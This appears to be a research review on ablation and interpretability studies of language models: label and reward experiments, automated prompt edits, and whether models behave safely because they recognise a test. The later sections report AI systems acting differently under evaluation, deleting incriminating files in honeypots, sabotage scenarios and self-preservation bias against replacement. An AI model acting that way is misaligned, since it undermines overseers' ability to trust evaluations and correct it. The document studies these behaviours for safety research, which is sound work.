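Across 17 datasets, the average sensitivity of accuracy was about 0.31 with the direct method, so going from all correct to all wrong labels would lower accuracy by about 31 percentage points. On individual datasets, the sensitivity ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, with the highest value on a hate-speech dataset. The model tended to do poorly anyway on datasets with a sensitivity below 0.1, which supports the objection about guessing. The channel method reduced the sensitivity, so part of the disagreement comes from how the two groups got answers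 from the models.

Yoo and colleagues also compared the damage from random labels with the total benefit of the examples:

share that depends on correct labels = (correct − random) / (correct − no examples)

Suppose a model scores 80% with correct labels, 72% with random labels and 60% without examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowers the score by only 8 points, but that is 40% of the 20 points that the correctly labelled examples added.

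### Reversed and meaningless labels

Random labels show whether a model needs the correct labels, but not whether it could learn new ones. To test this, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed every label in the examples but still scored answers by the true labels. Small models changed their answers little. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below guessing, so it had mostly followed the reversed labels. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but versions further trained to follow instructions never fell below guessing, so the effect also depends on how a model was trained.

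Wei and colleagues attribute the ability to override a label's usual meaning to model size. The OpenAI comparison is weak evidence for this, because the accuracy of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, fell only to chance, and OpenAI has not published the size of text-davinci-002. The PaLM results are more convincing because all three sizes were trained on the same data with the same procedure. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the versions with 8 and 62 billion weights performed at chance when judging whether one sentence follows from another, while the version with 540 billion weights did well above chance.

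*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reconciles these findings by separating two abilities. Models of all sizes can recognise a familiar task from examples, even without correct labels, and this ability improves little with more examples or a larger model. The other ability, learning a new link between texts and labels, improves with both. Function vector heads might do some of the recognising, but changing the labels cannot test this.

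Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, compared correct and reversed labels in eight newer models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight examples, in per cent:

| Task | No examples | Correct labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| News topics (AG News) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 |
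| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 69.5 | 79.3 | 52.8 |

On duplicate questions, examples with wrong labels kept most of the benefit of correctly labelled ones, as Min and colleagues would predict. On film reviews, wrong labels lowered accuracy far more than correct labels raised it. Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot learn reversed labels, partly because a measure called the "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But that measure is always zero, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one. Accuracy is better evidence, and on film reviews it ended up near 50%, so the model followed the reversed labels about half the time.

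A model can also learn from labels even if it performs barely better with correct labels than with random ones. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found this in two small models that do not rely mainly on attention. The models learned reversed labels when their answers were scored against those reversed labels.

Newer work suggests that random labels do so little harm partly because they still show every possible answer. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models eight examples that all had the label "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51–86% when the examples used both labels equally. Always answering "cat" is reasonable given such a prompt, so a variant with five different nonsense words as labels is more informative. The models put 42–67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on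 "dog".

Liu had to intervene inside a model to find where this happens. In Pythia-1B, replacing the attention outputs of three layers with those from a prompt with balanced labels raised the probability of "dog" from 4.8% to 43.1%, close to the 44.3% that the balanced prompt gave. However, zeroing the heads that seemed most responsible did not remove the effect, and it worsened the model's performance on balanced prompts.

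### Rewards that do not mark correct answers

Developers improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to a maths problem, the program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The obvious explanation is that the model improves because it learns from the reward which answers are correct.

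Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by changing only the reward in training. The table shows how much each reward improved the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba maths model, on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
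| A wrong answer that the original model often gave | 24.1 |
| Chance (half of all answers, at random) | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The random reward is the cleanest ablation because it carries no information about the answer. It still produced 74% of the normal gain. The result was similar whether the chance of a reward was 0.1% or 70%, while a chance of zero changed nothing, as expected. The reward for wrong answers is harder to interpret. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, and that the model still had to produce an answer the program could read to earn this reward.

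General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with most of the rewards, including the one for wrong answers, but the results were very different in other model families. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse with uninformative rewards, and the OLMo models improved substantially only when the reward was for correct answers. Shao and colleagues therefore advise researchers, many of whom had drawn conclusions from Qwen alone, to test new rewards on several model families.

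Training with a different reward can reach a similar score through different changes in the model's behaviour, so the 74% does not mean that three-quarters of the normal gain has nothing to do with correct answers. Under the random reward, the model increasingly wrote Python code in its answers. With correct rewards, its use of code also rose at first, but then fell as its reasoning in words improved.

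### Writing code that never runs

Before the training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model could not run it and made up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, about 90% or more of the answers contained code. Shao and colleagues proposed that the training had strengthened a useful habit the model already had.

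They tested whether writing code explains the effect of the rewards by changing the prompt and then the reward. Making the model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% with no training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, so writing code does not help every model. They then gave each reward only to answers without code. The reward for boxed answers no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the reward for wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH-500 and somewhat less well on harder problems. Writing code therefore explains the effect of the reward for boxed answers much better than the effect of the reward for wrong answers.

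Clipping, a rule in the training algorithm GRPO, may explain how a random reward can strengthen a behaviour. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, so random rewards should make an answer more likely as often as less likely. But clipping stops GRPO from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved too far from its starting value. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20%. If a token starts at a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which it can't reach because a probability can't exceed 1. The lower limit is 0.68, and below it GRPO applies only updates that raise the probability. On average, clipping can therefore only raise this token's probability. Wu and colleagues argue that a token starting at 0.5, with limits of 0.4 and 0.6, gets almost no net change, so random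 rewards would strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably increased accuracy or the use of code. But runs without clipping varied widely, and some improved by chance. They left the mechanism open in their 2025 version, but in the February 2026 revision they give clipping as the explanation and state that such gains may "not reflect genuine capability improvements".

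### Had the model seen the test?

Wu and colleagues proposed that random rewards strengthen a model's memory of the test itself. They showed models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, while Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On problems from a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly. These results are strong evidence that Qwen's training data had included much of MATH-500.

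Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems at random, which could not have been in any model's training data, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. The model improved steadily when the reward measured how close an answer was to the correct one. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, and rewarding the opposite of correctness quickly ruined its performance. They conclude that memorised answers, rather than strong maths ability, explain the original gains.

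The test separates those explanations less cleanly than the paper suggests. Long calculations with decimals differ from MATH-500 problems in more than whether the model has seen them, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. A better control would use new problems of the same kind as the old ones. Shao and colleagues came close to this by using two editions of AIME, a mathematics competition. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised scores by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, written after the models' training data ended, the uninformative rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. That fits memorisation, though each edition has only 30 problems.

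The starting score was another problem, because Qwen's base models do much worse with the official chat format than without it. Training can therefore seem to improve their reasoning when it has only taught them to handle the format. Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain only brought it up to what the untrained model could do without that format. Shao and colleagues had themselves noticed that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could raise the model's score substantially. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers with official or standardised ones, and argued that reinforcement learning should at least beat putting a few examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

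In response to these disputes, researchers adopted stricter controls. They tested several model families on problems newer than the model, measured the starting score with a good prompt, and used a random reward for comparison. The cause is still unsettled. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, lists clipping, contamination and the strength of the original model as competing explanations. To support the last, it cites work that found the effect of clipping too small to matter and saw gains in models other than Qwen. The studies used different prompts, clipping and models, so their results are hard to compare. The explanations may also overlap, since clipping could strengthen both a habit of writing code and a memorised answer.

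More recent work examines what the model had learned beforehand. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside Qwen for a switch from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained checkpoints from different stages of a model's development with either random or correct rewards. Early checkpoints hardly improved with either, and later ones improved with correct rewards. Some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy, but only after a further stage of training. The paper therefore uses random rewards to look for abilities that a model already has but doesn't reliably use.

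### Automating prompt edits

Researchers designed the label and reward experiments by hand, each for one explanation. CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, automates the search for an explanation and the experiments that test it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, developed it at Anthropic and in its fellows programme. It has four steps:

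1. Collect 30 responses from the model under study to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. Have a second model read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an AI agent run 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, editing the prompt each time and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have a separate model judge how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

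In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made a mistake about the range in 26 of 30 responses, and in 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b". Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also caused the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not.

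These edits are good evidence that the names cause the mistake. According to CHIVE's explanation, Gemma relies on the names instead of working through the arithmetic, but the experiments do not test whether it skips the arithmetic. Gemma might do the arithmetic correctly in some layers and then override the result.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the move is at most 15. The gap between these thresholds is sensible for samples of 30. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the difference between two such samples has a standard error of about 13 points, so a change of 15 could easily be chance and a change of 50 could not. They also exclude edits that change several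 things at once, and behaviours that shift for no apparent reason, such as the choice of a character's name in a story.

### Can reading activations predict the effect of an edit?

The measured effects can be used to test tools that read a model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also call one of three tools up to five times: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle that answers questions about activations, or a natural-language autoencoder that describes an activation in words.

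None of the tools improved the agents' predictions. This was true for both models under study and for agents from three companies, and it remained true after another model spent a night trying to improve how the agents used the tools. The agents did use the tools' output. In the randomNum case, one tool's description of Gemma "generating a random integer between min and max" helped the agent, but in other cases the output left out the cause or pointed to a wrong one. Descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that worked. Probes, similarly, can detect a feature and a behaviour without showing that one causes the other.

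Agents could only read activations, not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The test is therefore not evidence against ablation or patching. It is also unclear how well any tool could have done, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

A model has no obvious advantage in predicting its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and both improved, even on kinds of prompts not covered in training. But in a separate test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they trained each model on data about itself and on data about the other. Each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did. The improvement therefore seems to come from the training examples rather than from any special access to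 the model's own computation.

### Harder cases

The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, where an agent had to find a hidden quirk that researchers had trained into a model. After such training, the model's activations often contain traces of something that isn't in the prompt, such as a secret word. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is usually a visible part of the prompt, so a tool that reports it adds little to the transcript.

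Karvonen and colleagues give further reasons why their result may not apply when Anthropic uses these tools to assess its own models. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. A more complex behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be represented more clearly in the activations. Anthropic also often investigates what a model believed, such as whether it considered a forbidden shortcut legitimate, and it may concentrate on cases where a tool gave an unusually specific answer.

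But they don't think these differences remove the problem. A claim about what a model believed is often reassuring only because it implies a causal claim, that the model would have acted differently if it had believed something else. They consider the tools' failure on simple, checkable cases a bad sign for harder ones, and advise treating causal claims based on such tools only as "suggestive evidence". They also recommend reporting what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone.

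Samuel Marks, who supervised the work, had thought the tools might help in this test. In a forum discussion of the results, he gives the example of a model that chose an option because it came first in a list. That cause is hard to guess from the transcript, but a tool might have revealed it. He expects the tools to be most useful where researchers cannot make a clean edit, for example when a model gives answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice, or when it avoids serious harm because it suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so.

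## Does a model behave safely because it recognises a test?

Before releasing a model, developers check whether it refuses harmful requests and resists opportunities to cheat. Models often recognise such tests. A model may write in its reasoning that the user is probably testing it, and then refuse. If it refuses because it recognises the test, the result may not predict what it will do for a real user. But it may instead have refused because the request was harmful.

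In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) collected about 500 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful prompts, chosen because they often made the model mention a test. The model refused in 34.7% of the responses that did not mention a test and in 79.8% of those that mentioned a test of its safety. Comparing refusal rates cannot establish that recognising a test causes the model to refuse, because a prompt that looks especially harmful could make it both mention a test and refuse.

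An ablation could show whether a model refuses because it recognises a test or because the request is harmful. Removing the model's evaluation awareness should lower refusals in the first case and leave them unchanged in the second. The difficulty is removing that awareness without changing anything else in the model.

It is also hard to confirm that a model's awareness of being tested is gone. Researchers usually measure this awareness by having another model search the reasoning for remarks about a test, which misses any awareness the model doesn't state. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests spontaneously in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked afterwards whether the interaction had been a test,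 the detection rate was 45.5% for Opus 4.6, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. The question may have prompted the recognition, so these figures don't show how often either model had recognised the test at the time.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an early intervention on a commercial model. Anthropic picked 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences in activations between paired prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing a conversation. Anthropic steered the model away from each direction, one at a time, and counted misaligned actions, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct.

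| Test | Responses that mention a test, intact model | Misaligned actions, intact model | Misaligned actions, steered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 scenarios) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a control on the honeypots, Anthropic steered the model away from ten random features. This reduced remarks about tests less than the original steering did and caused no misaligned actions, so a disturbance of that size does not by itself explain the result. The control matches the ten chosen features in size, but not the four prompt differences, which Anthropic did not scale to a standard size. The sabotage result is weak because a few per cent of 50 scenarios is only one or a few cases.

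In one honeypot, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. The steered model deleted them without reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic treats this as suggestive evidence that the model had refused partly because it recognised the test without saying so, but adds that the steering may simply have made the model reason worse.

Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. But even under the most effective steering, the model misbehaved less than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of the honeypots. Recognising a test might just remind the model of its principles, so the dependence need not involve deception.

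Anthropic could not rule out that its directions combined awareness of being tested with ethical behaviour. It considers this less likely because neither the prompts nor the feature labels refer to good or bad conduct. That argument is weaker for the feature labelled "Fake or suspicious content", which had some of the strongest effects in another set of simulated conversations. A model that is less sensitive to suspicious content might also respond less cautiously to a suspicious instruction, whether or not it recognises the instruction as a test.

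### A model with a known reaction to tests

Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model whose reaction to tests they know in advance. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Python type hints (notes in code about the kind of data a variable holds) more often during tests than in ordinary use. They first trained it on documents that described this behaviour and stated that a certain cue always meant a test, then trained it to write type hints in test settings.

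Steering away from evaluation awareness made the model behave as it would in ordinary use, even when the cue was present. Hua and colleagues had built the steering vector from the model before this training, so the vector could not contain the learned link between tests and type hints. This is better evidence that the steering worked by changing the model's awareness of being evaluated than Anthropic could get from a model whose learned behaviours were unknown. It does not show how often ordinary models behave safely because they recognise a test.

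Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026), in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used similar models but changed the written reasoning instead of the activations. They resampled parts of the reasoning until they could detect no remarks about a test. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and another 65.3 points more often. A difference in behaviour can therefore remain after such remarks are removed.

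### What probes find and what models state

A probe might detect awareness of being tested that a model doesn't mention. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues found that linear probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in Llama-3.3-70B (*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, 2025). Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau later checked whether probes agree with models' remarks (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026). They built a probe for each of six models from pairs of sentences such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At its best layer, every probe scored above 0.7 at separating tests from real conversations, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

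They then gave each model 1,000 prompts from an honesty test and compared the probe's score with how clearly the model stated that it suspected a test. The correlation was below 0.19 at every layer of every model. In four of the six models, scores from a random direction correlated at least as strongly.

This is partly because the data varied little. Between 93.9% and 99.8% of the responses contained no sign of awareness, and all the prompts came from the same test. The result shows that neither measure can replace the other on a single prompt, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

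Steering models towards the evaluation side of the probe's direction made them mention tests more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. However, the direction came from sentences about evaluators, so steering may make models talk more about evaluation without changing whether they recognise a test.

To find a better measure of test recognition, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer when it recognised a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers. This rose to 94.3% when the prompt stated that the model was under evaluation, and fell to zero when the prompt stated that it was not.

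They then used three kinds of tool to try to predict the sign from earlier activations. At the position where the tools worked best, the best probe had a median score of 0.66 over four datasets. The best readout from a method that translates activations into likely words scored 0.72, and the best from an activation oracle scored 0.63. On one dataset, all three performed close to chance. These results agree with Karvonen and colleagues, who urge caution about tools that read activations.

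The same experiment shows again that how well a direction predicts a behaviour can differ from how well it controls it. On EvalAwareBench, a set of tasks for measuring evaluation awareness, the direction used by Hua and colleagues predicted the sign no better than guessing (0.49). Yet steering along it raised the sign's frequency from 11.7% to 56.4%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%.

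The sign may not measure the kind of awareness that matters most for safety, though. With no statement about evaluation in the prompt, it appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but rarely in answers to harmful requests. It seems to track whether a prompt looks like an exam question more than whether the model suspects the user's motives.

### When a direction also carries refusal

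A steering vector that overlaps with a direction that makes the model refuse can lower refusals even if evaluation awareness plays no part. Random features are a poor control for this overlap, as they are for other overlapping directions. Zhuang and Aranguri cite a replication by Read and colleagues in which unrelated vectors matched the effect of vectors built to suppress awareness.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found signs of the problem in QwQ-32B, an open Alibaba reasoning model. They steered the model with a vector made by Hua and colleagues' method and tested it on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents. Refusals fell from 31.0% to 23.1%, but the share of responses that mentioned a test fell only from 14.0% to 11.0%, a drop that could be chance. The steering had weakened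 either unstated awareness or refusal itself.

### Three pathways in QwQ-32B

To separate these possibilities, Feng and colleagues ranked the model's neurons by how differently they behaved between sentences that mentioned a test and the other sentences in the same reasoning. They then fixed the highest-ranked neurons at their average activation in those other sentences, a form of mean ablation. With 5,000 neurons fixed, at most 1.4% of responses mentioned a test in any of the main experiments.

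Refusals fell too, and Feng and colleagues considered three pathways by which the ablation could have caused this:

- **Removed text.** The model reads its own reasoning before it answers, and the reasoning no longer contains a remark about a test.
- **Unstated awareness.** The model recognises tests less, whether or not it would have mentioned them.
- **A shared refusal component.** The same neurons also push the model towards refusing, and the ablation removes that push.

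They first checked whether the removed text could be the whole explanation. They used questions on which the model mentioned no test before or after the ablation, so there was no remark to remove. With 30,000 neurons fixed, refusals on these questions still fell from 56.5% to 46.4%.

Feng and colleagues next isolated the refusal component. In each layer, they estimated a direction that separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. They then repeated the ablation but projected that direction out of the resulting change, so the layer's output along the refusal direction did not change.

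Suppose a layer's output has two numbers, and the first is its component along the refusal direction. If the full ablation changes the output by (−3, −4), the version that spares the refusal direction changes it by (0, −4). The two versions differ only in the refusal component, so any difference in refusals must come from that component.

On SorryBench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, the intact model refused 59.7% of the time. With 10,000 neurons fixed, it refused 54.0% of the time, or 57.3% when refusal was spared. The refusal component therefore accounts for about 3.3 of the 5.7 points lost. Feng and colleagues divided the other 2.4 points according to whether the intact model's response had mentioned a test. Only about 0.2 points came from responses that had. The table gives the shares for three sizes of ablation, with 95% intervals in brackets:

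| Neurons fixed | Fall in refusals (points) | Removed text | Unstated awareness and other changes | Shared refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

This is a mediation analysis, which divides a total effect among the routes that could have produced it. The clearest finding is that the model's remarks about being tested have little effect on refusals. In support of this, fixing only 1,000 neurons lowered the share of EvalAwareBench responses showing awareness of a safety test from 18.7% to 2.7%, but refusals hardly changed on the SorryBench questions without such remarks and stayed close to their original level on AgentHarm.

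The 39–47% share for unstated awareness is less certain. It is what remains after subtracting the other two shares, so it includes any other internal change that affects refusal. If the estimated refusal directions are incomplete, it also includes part of the refusal component. But the ablation also weakened unstated awareness in the responses that had mentioned a test, so some of the 4–10% may be due to unstated awareness. Adding the two shares gives a safer upper limit of 43–52%.

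The refusal component also has two possible explanations. The neurons may respond to both tests and danger, in which case the fall in refusals is little evidence of evaluation awareness. Or they may become active because the model recognises a test, and then push it towards refusing. Awareness would then lead directly to refusal, which is what evaluators worry about. Sparing the component from ablation gives the same result in both cases. Comparing the neurons' activity on harmful requests that look like tests with their activity on equally harmful ones that don't could show which explanation is right. Until that is done, the 48–57% figure does not show that about half of the effect is unrelated to awareness.

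### What the random neurons show

As a matched control, Feng and colleagues fixed the same number of neurons in each layer, chosen at random from outside the 50,000 highest-ranked. This had little effect on remarks about tests. On the questions without such remarks, it never changed refusals by more than 2.0 points, so the number of neurons fixed cannot explain the ten-point fall.

The control gave weaker evidence of a specific effect on unstated awareness, which Feng and colleagues measured with a probe. On prompts alone, before the model began to reason, fixing 30,000 chosen neurons lowered the probe's score by 1.98, while fixing 30,000 random ones lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the drop could therefore come from disturbing so many neurons, and only the remaining 0.91 is evidence of a specific effect on whatever the probe measures.

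The random neurons were also not matched to the chosen ones on refusal. The chosen sets contained four to six times as many neurons that write strongly along the refusal direction as the random sets did, although even a chosen set of 30,000 contained only 111. A closer control would fix the activations of neurons that affect refusal as much as the chosen ones but do not respond to mentions of a test.

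With 30,000 neurons fixed, QwQ-32B performed about as well as before on other tasks. It scored 83.9% on maths problems, compared with 84.0% before, and its scores on science questions and instruction-following also changed little. These checks used only the first 100 questions of each test, so they could have missed a small loss.

### Different tests, different effects

The effect of test awareness can depend on what the model thinks is being tested. In Zhuang and Aranguri's data, Qwen3-32B complied with 57% of harmful requests when it thought the user was testing its abilities, and with 25% when it thought the user was testing its safety. Among responses that mentioned a test, steering towards evaluation awareness reduced the share that mentioned only safety from 43.9% to 19.4%. A single figure for how much awareness an intervention suppresses may not show such a shift.

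Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences of each kind into the model's reasoning to test whether the sentences cause the difference. They write in one place that the sentences about abilities reduced compliance, and in another that the same sentences reduced refusals. The experiment suggests that the wording matters, but the direction of the effect is unclear.

The effect also varies between models. In an early steering study, *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that awareness increased compliance with harmful requests in some models and decreased it in others, by different amounts. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which adding or removing remarks about a test changed the answers of open reasoning models little or not at all.

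Suppression also changed little in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models whether a company should replace its current AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered once as the current system and once as the replacement. They counted a case as self-preservation if the model favoured itself both times.

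Steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B against evaluation awareness barely changed its self-preservation rate, from 56.7% to 56.2%. Steering towards awareness lowered the rate to 39.9%. Awareness can therefore make this model look safer, but its original score does not seem to have depended on it. The suppression test is weak because only 0.8% of the unmodified model's outputs mentioned a test, so there may have been little awareness to remove.

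In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the rate fell from 33.2% to 22.4% with steering against awareness and to 27.0% with steering towards it. If awareness affected the rate, the two kinds of steering should have moved it in opposite directions. Both falls could be noise, since the intact model's rate had a standard deviation of 15 points between runs. They could also be a side effect of steering in general, which steering with a random vector would have helped to detect.

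Migliarini and colleagues also tried the simplest intervention, telling the model in the prompt that it was in an evaluation. The thinking model's self-preservation rate fell to 19.7%, again within the range of that noise. In the version without extended reasoning, the rate rose from 76.6% to 78.7%.
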